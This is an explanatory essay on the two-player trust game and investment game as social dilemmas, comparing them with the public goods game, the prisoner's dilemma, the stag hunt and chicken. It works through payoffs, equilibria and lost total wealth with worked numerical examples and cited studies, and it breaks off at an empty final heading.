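# The two-player trust game as a social dilemma: how self-interested trustees lower total wealth

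## How the trust game is played

The trust game is a two-player game that economists and psychologists use to study trust between strangers. One player, the investor, may send money to the other, the trustee. The experimenter increases the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much of it, if any, to return, with no contract requiring repayment. In the basic version, the players are anonymous and interact only once, which game theorists call a one-shot game.

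In an example game, both players start with $10. The investor sends $5, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee receives $15 and sends back $7. The investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18, raising their combined total from $20 to $30. The trustee could have kept the $7 and ended with $25, leaving the investor with $5. Trustees returned a similar amount in the experiment that made the game famous, where investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, according to EconPort's online handbook summary of the paper *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

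### The investment game

Economists call this version the investment game. Write E1 and E2 for the starting sums of the investor and the trustee, s for the amount sent, m for the multiplier and r for the amount returned. At the end

- the investor has E1 − s + r
- the trustee has E2 + ms − r

In the play above, the investor ends with 10 − 5 + 7 = 12 and the trustee with 10 + (3 × 5) − 7 = 18. The investor may choose any s from 0 to E1, and m is always greater than 1. Under the rules in EconPort's *Investment Game*, each dollar the investor sends is tripled, but the multiplier does not apply to money the trustee returns, so returning a dollar costs the trustee exactly one dollar.

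Versions of the game differ slightly in how much the trustee can return. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) let the trustee return any amount up to E2 + ms, which is everything the trustee holds. Under the original rules, as Johnson and Mislin describe them in *Cultures of Kindness*, the trustee can return money only from the tripled sum. The difference does not affect a trustee who intends to keep everything.

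The trustee's starting sum matters more. The original experiment gave both players $10, but many later studies gave the trustee nothing, which Johnson and Mislin presume was to save money. With E2 = 0, the opening example ends at $12 and $8 instead of $12 and $18, and the trustee starts out poorer than the investor. An investor who dislikes inequality then has a reason to send money even without expecting any back.

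In the trust game, the experimenter multiplies the money that the investor hands over, and this increase represents the gain from trade. The experiment in *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness* illustrated this with a story. The investor is a farmer with goods worth 50 points at the village market. A stranger travelling to the city offers to sell the goods there. If the farmer hands them over, 50 points become 150, and the stranger can bring back 100, 75, 50 or none. If the stranger brings back 100, each of them is 50 points better off than if the farmer had gone to the village market.

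### The binary trust game

The farmer could hand over everything or nothing. The binary trust game restricts the trustee in the same way, so each player has two choices and the game can be drawn as a small tree.

```
Investor
 |
 |-- does not trust ............ investor P1 = 5    trustee P2 = 5
 |
 |-- trusts --> Trustee
                 |
                 |-- honours ... investor R1 = 10   trustee R2 = 10
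                 |
                 |-- abuses .... investor S1 = 0    trustee T2 = 15
```

These dollar amounts come from *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer. The letters stand for punishment (P), reward (R), sucker (S) and temptation (T), and come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. In the trust game, P is what the players get if the investor doesn't trust the trustee, and R is what they get if the trustee honours the investor's trust. S1 and T2 are what the investor and the trustee get if the trustee abuses that trust.

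The order of the payoffs makes the tree a trust game, and the particular numbers matter much less. For the investor, S1 < P1 < R1, so trusting loses money if the trustee abuses the trust and earns money if the trustee honours it. For the trustee, P2 < R2 < T2, so honouring trust pays more than never receiving it, and abusing it pays the most.

Changing one payoff can remove the dilemma. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) uses a trust game with payoffs of (0, 0) for no trust, (2, 2) for trust honoured and (−1, 5) for trust abused, with the investor's payoff first. He then changes the trustee's 5 to −1 and calls the result the Market Game. In his example, a baker hands a loaf over the counter before the customer has paid. The customer could run off with it, but she would risk being caught and being refused service in future, so stealing is not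 in her interest. The baker therefore needs to judge her interests correctly but does not need to trust her character.

Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, measure the investor's risk of trusting as (P1 − S1) / (R1 − S1), the possible loss divided by the difference between the best and worst results of trusting. With the payoffs in the tree, this is 5/10, or one half. The ratio is also the break-even probability, so an investor who cares only about average earnings should trust if the trustee is more than 50% likely to honour that trust, and should otherwise keep the $5.

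### How game theorists solve it

To predict what will happen in the tree, one has to know what the players want. The usual starting assumption, which makes the trust game a puzzle, is that they are self-interested, meaning that each cares only about their own money from the game. Raub and colleagues note that this assumption is not part of game theory itself, which can just as well handle players who care about fairness or about each other.

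If the investor trusts, the trustee gets $15 by abusing that trust and $10 by honouring it. If the investor does not trust, the trustee gets $5 and has no choice to make. Planning to abuse trust is therefore a weakly dominant strategy for the trustee, meaning that it never does worse than planning to honour it and sometimes does better. It is not strictly dominant, because the two plans pay the same when the investor does not trust. The investor has no dominant strategy. Trusting pays the investor $10 if the trustee honours the trust and $0 if the trustee abuses it, while not trusting pays $5 either way, so the investor's best choice depends on what they expect the trustee to do.

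The outcome can be predicted by backward induction, which means working out the last move first, then the moves before it. The trustee moves last and, if self-interested, takes $15 over $10. The investor therefore expects $0 from trusting and $5 from not trusting, so does not trust, and the game ends at (5, 5). By the same reasoning, the trustee in the investment game returns nothing (r = 0), so the investor sends nothing (s = 0).

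The pair of plans that backward induction picks out here, "do not trust" and "abuse if trusted", is a subgame-perfect equilibrium: neither player could do better by changing plan alone at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Suppose instead that the trustee intends to honour trust with a probability of 40%. The investor needs 50% to break even, so does not trust. Trusting would earn the investor $4 on average instead of $5, and the trustee earns $5 with any plan because the trustee's decision never comes up. Neither player can gain by changing plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Raub and colleagues show that the game has one such equilibrium for every probability of honouring trust up to the break-even chance. But if the investor did trust, the trustee would earn more by keeping the money every time. Subgame perfection therefore rules out all of these equilibria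 except the one in which the trustee is certain to abuse trust.

Both players end with $5 when each could have had $10. The move from (5, 5) to (10, 10) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. The move from (5, 5) to (0, 15) is not one, because the investor loses money. In the investment game, a range of returns can produce a Pareto improvement. In EconPort's example, the investor sends all $10, so the trustee holds $40. Any return between $10 and $30, inclusive, leaves both players at least as well off as they were at the start.

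Total wealth, the sum of the two players' money at the end, is a cruder measure. In the tree it is $10 without trust, $20 with trust honoured and $15 with trust abused. By this measure abused trust is better than no trust, though no investor would choose that outcome. The measure also leaves out everyone who is not playing. Raub and colleagues mention cartels and the Mafia, whose members gain by cooperating while the rest of society would be better off if that cooperation failed.

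With the payoffs in the tree, the players' total is $5 lower if the trustee abuses trust than if the trustee honours it. This is not true of trust games in general. In Sugden's version, the players hold 4 between them whether or not the trustee repays, and in the investment game, the return only moves money from one player to the other.

A social dilemma is a situation in which self-interested play leaves everyone worse off than they would be under another possible outcome. Raub and colleagues define it more formally as a game whose solution for rational players is open to a Pareto improvement. They note that whether a game qualifies can depend on one's theory of rational behavior, since some games have several equilibria and people disagree about which of them is the solution. The trust game avoids this problem because it has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. That equilibrium pays (5,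 5), and (10, 10) is better for both players.

The dilemma is lopsided because only the trustee can gain by exploiting the other player. An investor who holds back does so out of caution. Raub and colleagues call the trustee's motive greed and the investor's motive fear.

### Everyday cases, and where the game came from

Paying a seller in advance is the plainest example of the trust game outside the laboratory. A buyer on an online marketplace pays before the item ships, and the seller may then send the item, a counterfeit or nothing. Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, treat the buyer as the investor and the seller as the trustee, and note that most buyer-seller pairs on eBay trade only once. Lending works the same way. The lender hands over money that the borrower can put to better use, and the borrower later repays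 it or does not.

Both cases fit the sociologist James Coleman's description of trust situations, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) use in *Trust Games and Beyond* to test whether a game counts as a trust game. In this description, the investor trusts voluntarily, and time passes before the trustee acts. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the investor has given it, and full abuse leaves the investor worse off than giving none. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add that trust should be able to raise the players' combined payoff. Otherwise, withholding trust would not reduce total wealth.

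Sugden finds versions of the game in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) and Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Its modern form took shape in the years around 1990. In *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), the economist Partha Dasgupta was interested in how people make sacrifices to acquire a reputation for honesty. His example was a car salesman who can hand over either a reliable car or a lemon and earns more on the lemon, so a buyer has to decide whether to trust him.

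Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the lending version in the laboratory. One player chose whether to lend, and the other chose whether to repay or renege. They played the game eight times in a row, and each borrower had a small, known probability of receiving payoffs that made repaying the better choice. The experiment therefore studied reputation, since a borrower who would rather renege had a reason to repay in the early rounds to pass for an honest one.

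In 1990, David Kreps reduced the problem to a simple game tree with payoffs of (0, 0), (10, 10) and (−5, 15). Arce explains in *Taking corporate culture seriously* that Kreps saw the game as a model of corporate culture. In his view, people who work together face this choice constantly, and a company whose members have learned to trust each other makes gains that strangers would miss.

Five years later, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, let both players choose amounts instead of picking one of two options. They called this the investment game, but it is now also known as the trust game, originally the name of Kreps's game, and many authors now use that name only for the 1995 version. The amount sent measured how much the investor trusted the trustee, and the amount returned measured how far the trustee deserved that trust.

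Berg and colleagues also removed what keeps sellers and borrowers honest in ordinary life. Players interacted only once, so they had no reputation to protect. They could not sign contracts or threaten punishment, and the procedure hid each person's decisions even from the experimenters. Trustees therefore had nothing to gain by sending money back.

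## Theory: where wealth is lost when trustees are self-interested

If both players in the experiment of Berg and colleagues had been self-interested, and the investors had known it, no investor would have sent anything. Each pair would have ended with the $20 it started with, when it could have had $40. The pair misses out on the other $20 when the investor decides how much to send, since a trustee who keeps everything does not reduce the pair's total.

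### Solving the investment game from the last move

Suppose both players start with $10, the multiplier is 3, and the investor sends all $10. The trustee now holds $40 and the investor holds nothing. Each dollar the trustee returns leaves them with a dollar less, and the game ends after this choice, so they can't be rewarded later for returning money. A trustee who cares only about their own money therefore returns nothing.

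If the investor had sent $5, the trustee would hold $25 and face the same comparison. The amount sent changes how much the trustee has, but each dollar returned still costs the trustee one dollar. A self-interested trustee therefore returns nothing (r = 0), whatever the investor sent.

The investor ends with 10 − s + r. If r = 0, this becomes 10 − s, so the investor loses every dollar sent and does best to choose s = 0. Sending more does not change the trustee's best reply, which is to return nothing whether the investor sends $1 or $10. Both players end with $10. Cox (2004) points out in *How to identify trust and reciprocity* that this leaves the pair with $20 when it could have had as much as $40.

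### Adding up the two players' money

The total is the sum of the two final payoffs:

(E1 − s + r) + (E2 + ms − r) = E1 + E2 + (m − 1)s

The return r is added to the investor's payoff and subtracted from the trustee's, so it cancels out of the total. With the numbers above, the total is 20 + 2s. Each dollar the investor sends adds $2 to the pair's wealth, however much the trustee returns.

The pair's total wealth is largest when the investor sends everything. If the investor sends less, the total falls short of that maximum by (m − 1)(E1 − s), which here is $2 for every dollar held back. The shortfall is $20 if the investor sends nothing and $10 if the investor sends $5.

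| Sent | Returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | Total | Wealth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| $5 | $0 | $5 | $25 | $30 | $10 |
| $5 | $10 | $15 | $15 | $30 | $10 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $30 | $40 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $40 | $0 |

A trustee's selfishness lowers the pair's total wealth only by affecting what investors expect. An investor who sends $10 and gets nothing back has been cheated, but the pair still ends up twice as rich as one whose investor kept the money for fear of being cheated. The total falls later, if that investor or others who hear what happened stop sending money. When a suspicious investor sends nothing, the trustee ends with $10 and the pair misses out on a $20 gain, even if the trustee would have returned $20.

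Self-interested trustees, as a group, also lose. Each would like to be trusted and then keep the money, but investors expect this and send nothing, so each trustee ends with $10. If trustees returned $20, each would end with $20.

### Total wealth, Pareto improvements and equal shares

Measured by total wealth, all outcomes in which the investor sends $10 are equally good, even the one that leaves the investor with nothing. This is a weakness of the measure if one cares about the investor. The Pareto standard distinguishes these outcomes by whether either player ends up worse off than with no trust. Neither does as long as the amount returned, r, is between the amount sent, s, and the multiplied amount, ms. That range is $10 to $30 when the investor sends $10 and $5 to $15 when the investor sends $5.

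The outcome (0, 40) is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other possible outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Any money returned to the investor would come out of the trustee's $40. However, (0, 40) is not a Pareto improvement on the no-trust outcome, (10, 10), because the investor loses $10. The no-trust outcome is not Pareto-optimal, since other outcomes would leave both players better off.

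Equality is a different standard, and it can favour outcomes with less total wealth. If the investor sends nothing, both players have $10. If the investor sends $5 and the trustee returns $10, both have $15. Someone who judged only by equality would have no reason to prefer $20 each to either of these outcomes.

It is also not always obvious what an equal share is. Raub and colleagues describe two ways of sharing when the investor sends everything. The players can split the gain from trade equally, or they can divide all the money in proportion to what they started with. The two rules give the same answer when the starting sums are equal. Suppose instead the investor starts with $10 and the trustee with $30, and the multiplier is still 3. The pair then has $60 to divide.

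- Splitting the gain equally means returning $20, which leaves the players with $20 and $40.
- Dividing in proportion to the starting sums means returning $15, which leaves them with $15 and $45.
- Giving both the same final amount means returning $30, which leaves them with $30 each and the trustee no richer than before.

People can disagree about which of these is fair without disagreeing at all about how much wealth the investor's decision created.

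### Games in which abuse itself changes the total

The designer of a binary trust game sets each payoff separately, so abuse need not be a pure transfer. A trustee who abuses trust instead of honouring it gains T2 − R2, while the investor loses R1 − S1. If the investor loses more than the trustee gains, total wealth falls.

In the tree from Dunning and colleagues, abuse costs the investor $10 and gains the trustee only $5, so the pair ends up $5 poorer. Raising the trustee's payoff for abuse from 15 to 20 removes the loss, because the trustee then gains exactly what the investor loses. *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with this property. Each player starts with 100 Moroccan dirhams, and any amount the investor sends is quadrupled. If the investor sends all 100, the players hold 500 between them, whether the trustee is honest and leaves each with 250 or is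 dishonest and keeps it all.

In Kreps's game, the payoffs change from (10, 10) to (−5, 15) if the trustee abuses the investor's trust. The investor loses 15 and the trustee gains 5, so total wealth falls by half, from 20 to 10. The numbers vary between accounts. The online study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give (1, 1) and (−1, 2), so abuse again halves the total. James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) uses letters for the payoffs and gives only their order.

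The order of the payoffs in a trust game does not determine whether abuse destroys wealth. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, writes the payoffs as (0, 0) for no trust, (w, w) for trust honoured and (−y, w + x) for trust abused, where w, x and y are all positive. The total is 2w if the trustee honours trust and w + x − y if the trustee abuses it. Abuse therefore lowers the total if x is less than w + y, leaves it unchanged if they are equal, and raises it if x is greater. All three cases have the incentives of a trust game.

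Abuse of trust could raise or lower the pair's total wealth. Suppose a borrower owes a lender $10 and can turn that money into $15. If the borrower keeps it, the lender loses $10 and the borrower gains $15, so the pair is $5 richer, although the lender has good reason to be angry. Now suppose a seller saves $2 by shipping spoiled medicine, and the buyer, who would have gained $10 from good medicine, loses $20 instead. The pair is then worse off than if they had never traded.

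| Game | No trust | Trust honoured | Trust abused | Effect of abuse on the total | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunning and colleagues | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 15 | −5 | 1/2 |
| The same with 20 for abuse | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Kreps, as usually given | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | −5, 15 | −10 | 1/3 |
| Sugden | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Krueger and colleagues | 100, 100 | 250, 250 | 0, 500 | 0 | 2/5 |
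| Invented: the borrower | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 25 | +5 | 1/2 |
| Invented: the medicine | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | −20, 12 | −28 | 2/3 |

The last column gives the investor's break-even chance, which depends only on the investor's own three payoffs. A self-interested investor with a given belief about the trustee therefore sees no difference between the first two games and the borrower's game, even though abuse lowers the total in one, leaves it unchanged in another and raises it in the third.

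Evans and Krueger write that the initial act of trust multiplies the total wealth available to both players. This is true in the investment game whatever the trustee does, but in a binary game the order of the payoffs guarantees it only if the trustee honours the trust, as the medicine example shows.

### When trusting pays

In the investment game, the investor gains if the trustee returns more than the investor sent. The trustee receives m times the sum sent, so the investor breaks even when the trustee returns 1/m of the amount received, or one third when m is 3.

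If the trustee returns an average share k of whatever arrives, the investor ends on average with E1 + (km − 1)s. With m = 3 and k = 40%, each dollar sent returns $1.20, and an investor who cares only about average earnings should send all $10. With k = 30%, each dollar returns 90 cents, and the same investor should send nothing. A fixed expected share would justify sending $5 only at exact break-even. Krueger and colleagues likewise advise investors to trust fully if they trust at all, partly because of an earlier finding that trustees repay more than the investor sent only when the investor has sent everything. An investor who dislikes risk could still reasonably send part of the money.

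These thresholds mean that wealth can be lost even when most trustees are honest. Suppose 60% of trustees would return half of what they receive and the rest nothing. With a multiplier of 3, a dollar sent brings back $1.50 from an honest trustee, so 90 cents on average. A self-interested investor who knows these figures keeps the money, and every pair loses the $20 it could have gained, even those whose trustee would have shared. Sending money would be profitable on average only if more than two thirds of trustees were honest.

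For the binary game, the sociologist Coleman stated the condition for trusting in terms of gains and losses, which James writes as πG > (1 − π)L. Here π is the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, G is the investor's potential gain and L is the potential loss. In Kreps's game G is 10 and L is 5, so the investor expects to gain from trusting when π is above one third. This is the same threshold as (P1 − S1)/(R1 − S1).

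Snijders and Keren, whose model James also describes, replace the money in this formula with the investor's utility, meaning how much the investor values each amount. Investors who dislike risk then need a higher probability of repayment before they invest. If the value of money grows with its square root, each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. In the tree from Dunning and colleagues, an investor who values money this way needs a probability of √5/√10, or about 71%, while one who looks only at average earnings needs 50%. If both have the same opinion of trustees, the investor who dislikes risk turns down more deals, and the players lose more wealth.

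James objects that these models tell an investor what to do with an estimate of the probability π but don't explain where the estimate comes from. Assuming that trustees are self-interested fills that gap by setting π to zero. Krueger and colleagues similarly object that an investor facing a stranger has only a rough guess at the probability. The threshold is still useful to such an investor, who needs to judge only whether the probability is above or below, say, one third.

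The investor's threshold for trusting is also higher than the one that would maximise the pair's wealth. In the tree, the total is $10 without trust and at least $15 with it, so trusting raises the total however likely abuse is. But the investor bears the whole loss if the trustee abuses the trust and receives only half the money if the trustee honours it, so a sensible investor trusts only when the trustee is more than 50% likely to honour the trust. Below that, the investor's caution lowers the pair's total wealth.

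In the medicine example, trust raises the pair's total wealth by 20 if the seller is honest and lowers it by 8 if not, so the pair breaks even on average when the chance of honesty is 2/7, about 29%. The buyer needs a 67% chance to break even. Between those figures, a buyer who refuses to trust lowers the expected total, while below 29% refusal raises it.

### What a larger multiplier changes

A larger multiplier raises the gain from trusting and lowers the share the trustee must return to make trust worthwhile. The table below shows this for two players who start with $10 each. The fourth column assumes that the investor sends everything and the trustee either splits the total evenly or keeps it all.

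| Multiplier | Wealth lost if nothing is sent | Share the trustee must return | Chance of an even split needed | Amount sent if the investor expects no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | 1/2 | 2/3 | $0 |
| 3 | $20 | 1/3 | 1/2 | $0 |
| 4 | $30 | 1/4 | 2/5 | $0 |

The final column is the same in every row. Even at a multiplier of 100, returning a dollar would cost the trustee a dollar, so a self-interested trustee would return nothing, and an investor who was sure of this would send nothing. The pair would still end with $20 and miss a gain of $990. When the investor is certain that the trustee will return nothing, a higher multiplier only increases the gain they miss.

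A larger multiplier can make sending money worthwhile for an investor who thinks the trustee might be honest. An investor who sees a 45% chance of an even split should keep the money when the multiplier is 3 and send it when the multiplier is 4.

This assumes that trustees are just as likely to share when there is more to share. Evans and Krueger measure the trustee's temptation as (T2 − R2)/T2, the gain from abuse as a fraction of the largest payoff. When the alternative is an even split, this fraction is one half at every multiplier, but the amount the trustee gives up by sharing rises from $15 when the multiplier is 2 to $25 when it is 4. If trustees respond to the dollar amount, a larger multiplier could make them less reliable and cancel some of its benefit. The algebra does not show whether real people respond to the fraction or the dollar amount.

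### How much the argument assumes

Sugden's conditions for the no-trust outcome are that both players act on self-interest and that each knows this about the other. James makes the stronger assumption of common knowledge, in which each player also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Both conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones would do. The only belief that matters is the investor's belief about the trustee, because the trustee moves last and only has to compare two amounts of money.

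The investor's belief that the trustee is self-interested need not be correct. In a binary game it need not be certain either, because the investor will keep the money if they think the chance that the trustee is honest is below the break-even point. The argument would fail if the investor had a reasonable hope that the trustee cares about something besides money, such as fairness.

The loss also depends on the investor being self-interested. An investor who wanted to maximize the pair's total wealth would send all $10 even if certain of getting nothing back, because this raises the total from $20 to $40. Cox points out that an investor may send money out of concern for the trustee, so sending money does not by itself prove trust.

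Game theory does not assume self-interest, so Cox also objects to McCabe and colleagues' description of cooperation in such games as contrary to the theory. Players with other preferences can send and return money without making a mistake, and the same method of working backwards could predict this. The wealth loss therefore follows only if players are self-interested or if investors expect trustees to be.

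The result also does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen. Like the binary game, the investment game has many Nash equilibria. Raub and colleagues note that in some of them the trustee plans to give money back, but never more than the investor sent. If the trustee plans to return exactly what the investor sends, for example, the investor ends with $10 whatever amount they send, and so has no reason to send anything.

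A self-interested trustee would not carry out such a plan if any money arrived, so subgame perfection excludes it, as it does in the binary game. A more generous plan, such as returning $2 for every dollar sent, cannot be part of any equilibrium, because the investor would respond by sending everything and the trustee would then do better by keeping the money.

In every Nash equilibrium between self-interested players, the investor sends nothing and total wealth is $20. Subgame perfection adds only that the trustee would have kept any money sent, which doesn't change either player's wealth. The loss therefore follows from the assumption of self-interest under either equilibrium concept.

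### What protection costs

If the trustee could make a binding promise to return $11 of the $30, the investor would send all $10 and end with $11, and the trustee would end with $29 instead of $10. A self-interested trustee would therefore pay up to almost $20 for a way to make a binding promise. The trust game does not include one because, as Raub and colleagues explain, it is a noncooperative game, in which players can make binding agreements only if the rules include a move for making them.

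Outside the model, people who do not trust each other often still do business, but with safeguards. James criticises the standard game because it ends as soon as the investor declines to trust, whereas real investors have alternatives such as monitoring, insurance and litigation. In Raub and colleagues' interpretation of the investment game, a buyer who sends less is insisting on a more extensive contract, which protects the buyer but reduces the gains from trade.

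James adds two kinds of contract to the binary game. With Kreps's payoffs, suppose the investor can pay $1 to monitor the trustee and prove any abuse to an outside authority. If the authority fines an abuser $6, the trustee gets $10 for honouring trust and $15 − $6 = $9 for abusing it. The trustee therefore honours trust and pays no fine, leaving the investor with $9 and the trustee with $10. If the investor instead pays for monitoring and a $6 reward for honest behaviour, the trustee gets $16 for honouring trust and $15 for abusing it. The trustee again honours trust, leaving the investor with $3 and the trustee with $16. Under either contract, total wealth is $19, which is $1 less than when the trustee honours trust without a contract.

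The total is $19 in both cases. The reward, like the return in the investment game, only moves money from one player to the other, so the $1 spent on monitoring is the only loss. If monitoring cost $12, a fine would still leave the pair $8 richer than they would be without trust, but the investor would end up $2 poorer and would refuse the deal.

James doubts that these arrangements produce trust. In James's view, trust requires vulnerability, and an investor who relies on a fine is no longer vulnerable to the trustee. Total wealth doesn't depend on whether we call this trust, as long as the safeguards are cheap and somebody enforces them. Raub and colleagues point out that someone has to provide this enforcement. People benefit from it whether or not they have helped to pay for it, so providing it is also a social dilemma, with many more than two players.

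## Theory: the trust game beside the public goods game and other social dilemmas

Economists use the public goods game to study dilemmas with many players, such as who pays for courts and police. Each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the members, whether or not they contributed.

### The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma

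In Raub and colleagues' version, each of n players starts with the same sum, E, and contributes an amount g between 0 and E without knowing what the others contribute. The multiplier m is greater than 1 but smaller than n. Each player ends with

E − g + (m/n) × all contributions

Suppose two players have $10 each and the multiplier is 1.5. Each dollar contributed becomes $1.50, which is split equally, so the contributor loses 25 cents and the other player gains 75 cents. If both contribute everything, each ends with 0.75 × 20 = $15. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with $7.50 and the other with $17.50. If neither contributes, both keep their $10.

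Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy here. It pays $17.50 instead of $15 if the other player contributes, and $10 instead of $7.50 if not. Two self-interested players therefore end with $10 each when they could have had $15. The conflict arises because m is between 1 and n. If m were below 1, contributions would reduce the players' total money and nobody would want them. If m were above n, each dollar contributed would return more than a dollar to the contributor, and even a selfish player would contribute everything.

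The prisoner's dilemma reduces the choice to two options. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, tells the story behind the name. Two prisoners committed a crime together, but the district attorney can't prove it and offers each of them, separately, the chance to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both get a minimum one. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if neither does.

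Suppose a prisoner's dilemma is played for money instead of prison sentences. Two players who cooperate get $10 each, and two who defect get $5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $5 more whatever the other player does.

| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Total | Two-player public goods game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10, 10 | 20 | 15, 15 | 30 |
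| One defects | 0, 15 | 15 | 7.50, 17.50 | 25 |
| Both defect | 5, 5 | 10 | 10, 10 | 20 |

Raub and colleagues describe the two-player public goods game as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players choose how much to contribute, just as the investment game is a version of the binary trust game in which players choose how much to send and return. If players in the public goods game could contribute only $0 or $10, they would face the payoffs in the table, which are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma. If the investor could send only $0 or $10, and the trustee could return only $0 or $20, the investment game with a multiplier of 3 would become a binary trust game with payoffs of (10, 10), (20, 20) and (0, 40).

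In both cases the binary game allows more variety, because its designer can set every payoff separately. Limiting the investment game to two choices produces only trust games in which abusing trust transfers money without reducing the total. Limiting the public goods game in the same way produces only prisoner's dilemmas in which defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, here $2.50, because each dollar contributed costs its owner 25 cents whatever the other player does.

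The logic of the dilemma changes little in larger groups. Dawes cites a proof by Hamburger that a group game with evenly spaced payoffs, as in this public goods game, is equivalent to one in which each member plays the same two-person prisoner's dilemma against every other member at once. But in a larger group, the harm from one player holding back is spread more thinly. If ten players with $10 each all contribute and the multiplier is 2, each ends with $20. If one player holds back, that player ends with $28 and the other nine with $18. The group loses $10 in total, but each of the other nine loses only $2.

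### Whose defection lowers the total

The players' total in the public goods game is nE + (m − 1) × all contributions. The total in the investment game, E1 + E2 + (m − 1)s, has the same form, but s comes only from the investor. In the two-player public goods game above, each dollar either player withholds lowers the total by 50 cents. In the investment game with a multiplier of 3, each dollar the investor keeps lowers the total by $2, while a dollar the trustee keeps doesn't change it.

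A selfish player in the public goods game directly lowers total wealth. Keeping $10 gains that player $2.50 and costs the other player $7.50.

In a prisoner's dilemma, defection does not always lower the total payoff. In the notation of the binary trust game, with P now the payoff for mutual defection, the game requires only that T > R > P > S. If T rises from 15 to 25 in the example, this order still holds, but the total is $25 when only one player defects and $20 when both cooperate. Researchers usually rule this out by adding a second condition, 2R > T + S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that this condition, from Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 work, makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest total earnings. Dawes gives a different reason for the condition, which is that without it,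 players in a repeated game could take turns exploiting each other. With T at 25, they would average $12.50 a round, more than the $10 they get by cooperating every time.

Even with the second condition, a defection can raise the total if the other player is defecting too. Suppose T = 11, R = 10, P = 9 and S = 0. The total is $20 if both cooperate, $11 if one defects and $18 if both do, so a player who defects against a defector adds $7 to the total. The public goods game has no such cases, since a dollar contributed always adds the same amount to the total.

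### Greed and fear

A player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect to exploit a cooperator, or only to avoid losing out to a defector. Social scientists call these reasons greed and fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for differences between payoffs, not for feelings. Greed is T − R, the extra money a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the money a player saves by defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed and fear are each $5 for both players.

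The trust game divides greed and fear between the players. In the tree from Dunning and colleagues, greed is the $5 the trustee can gain by abusing trust, and fear is the $5 the investor can lose by trusting a trustee who abuses it. The investor has no greed motive, because holding back from an honest trustee would leave the investor with $5 instead of $10. The trustee has no fear motive, because the trustee chooses only after the investor has trusted.

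Other games contain just one of the two. The stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, has only fear. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth $10, a hare is worth $5 and a hunter whose partner has left gets nothing. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* notes that in the classic version, a hunter who goes for the hare gets the same whatever the partner does. Nobody gains by leaving a partner who stays, so the only reason to go after a hare is the suspicion that the partner will.

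In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) point out in *The psychology of social dilemmas* that the best choice depends on the other driver. If the other driver will swerve, it is better to drive on, but if not, it is better to swerve and lose than to die. Chicken therefore has greed without fear. Played for money, it is the prisoner's dilemma above with the two lowest payoffs swapped, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

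The trust game resembles a stag hunt for the investor and a prisoner's dilemma for the trustee. In Dunning and colleagues' version, the investor has the same payoffs as a player in a stag hunt, with $10 if both players cooperate, $0 for cooperating alone and $5 for holding back. Once trusted, the trustee can take $10 by cooperating or $15 by defecting, the same choice a prisoner's dilemma player has when their partner has cooperated.

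The investor's position is still worse than the hunter's. A hunter worries that the partner will leave out of fear, and the two could settle the matter by exchanging convincing promises, since both would rather keep such a promise than break it. The investor worries that the trustee is greedy, and a promise does not help much because a trustee who wants only money would make the promise and then keep the money anyway.

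Fear and greed also call for different remedies. Suppose an insurer pays investors $6 whenever a trustee abuses their trust. The investor now prefers to trust, since the worst result is $6 instead of $0. A self-interested trustee still takes the $15, so the investor ends with $6 and the insurer loses $6, for a total of $15 across all three. A $6 fine for abuse, as in James's contract, makes the trustee honest. The investor then has no reason to fear abuse, and the total is $20 before any enforcement costs.

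Fining the trustee is enough to fix the trust game, but fining only one player would not fix the prisoner's dilemma, where both players have a reason to exploit the other and so both need a reason to cooperate. If only one of them had to pay $6 for defecting, that player would cooperate whatever the other did, and the other would defect and collect $15.

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma have produced conflicting results on how much people respond to greed and how much to fear. Gächter and colleagues found that the gain from mutual cooperation predicted behaviour more reliably than either.

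### Games that resemble the trust game

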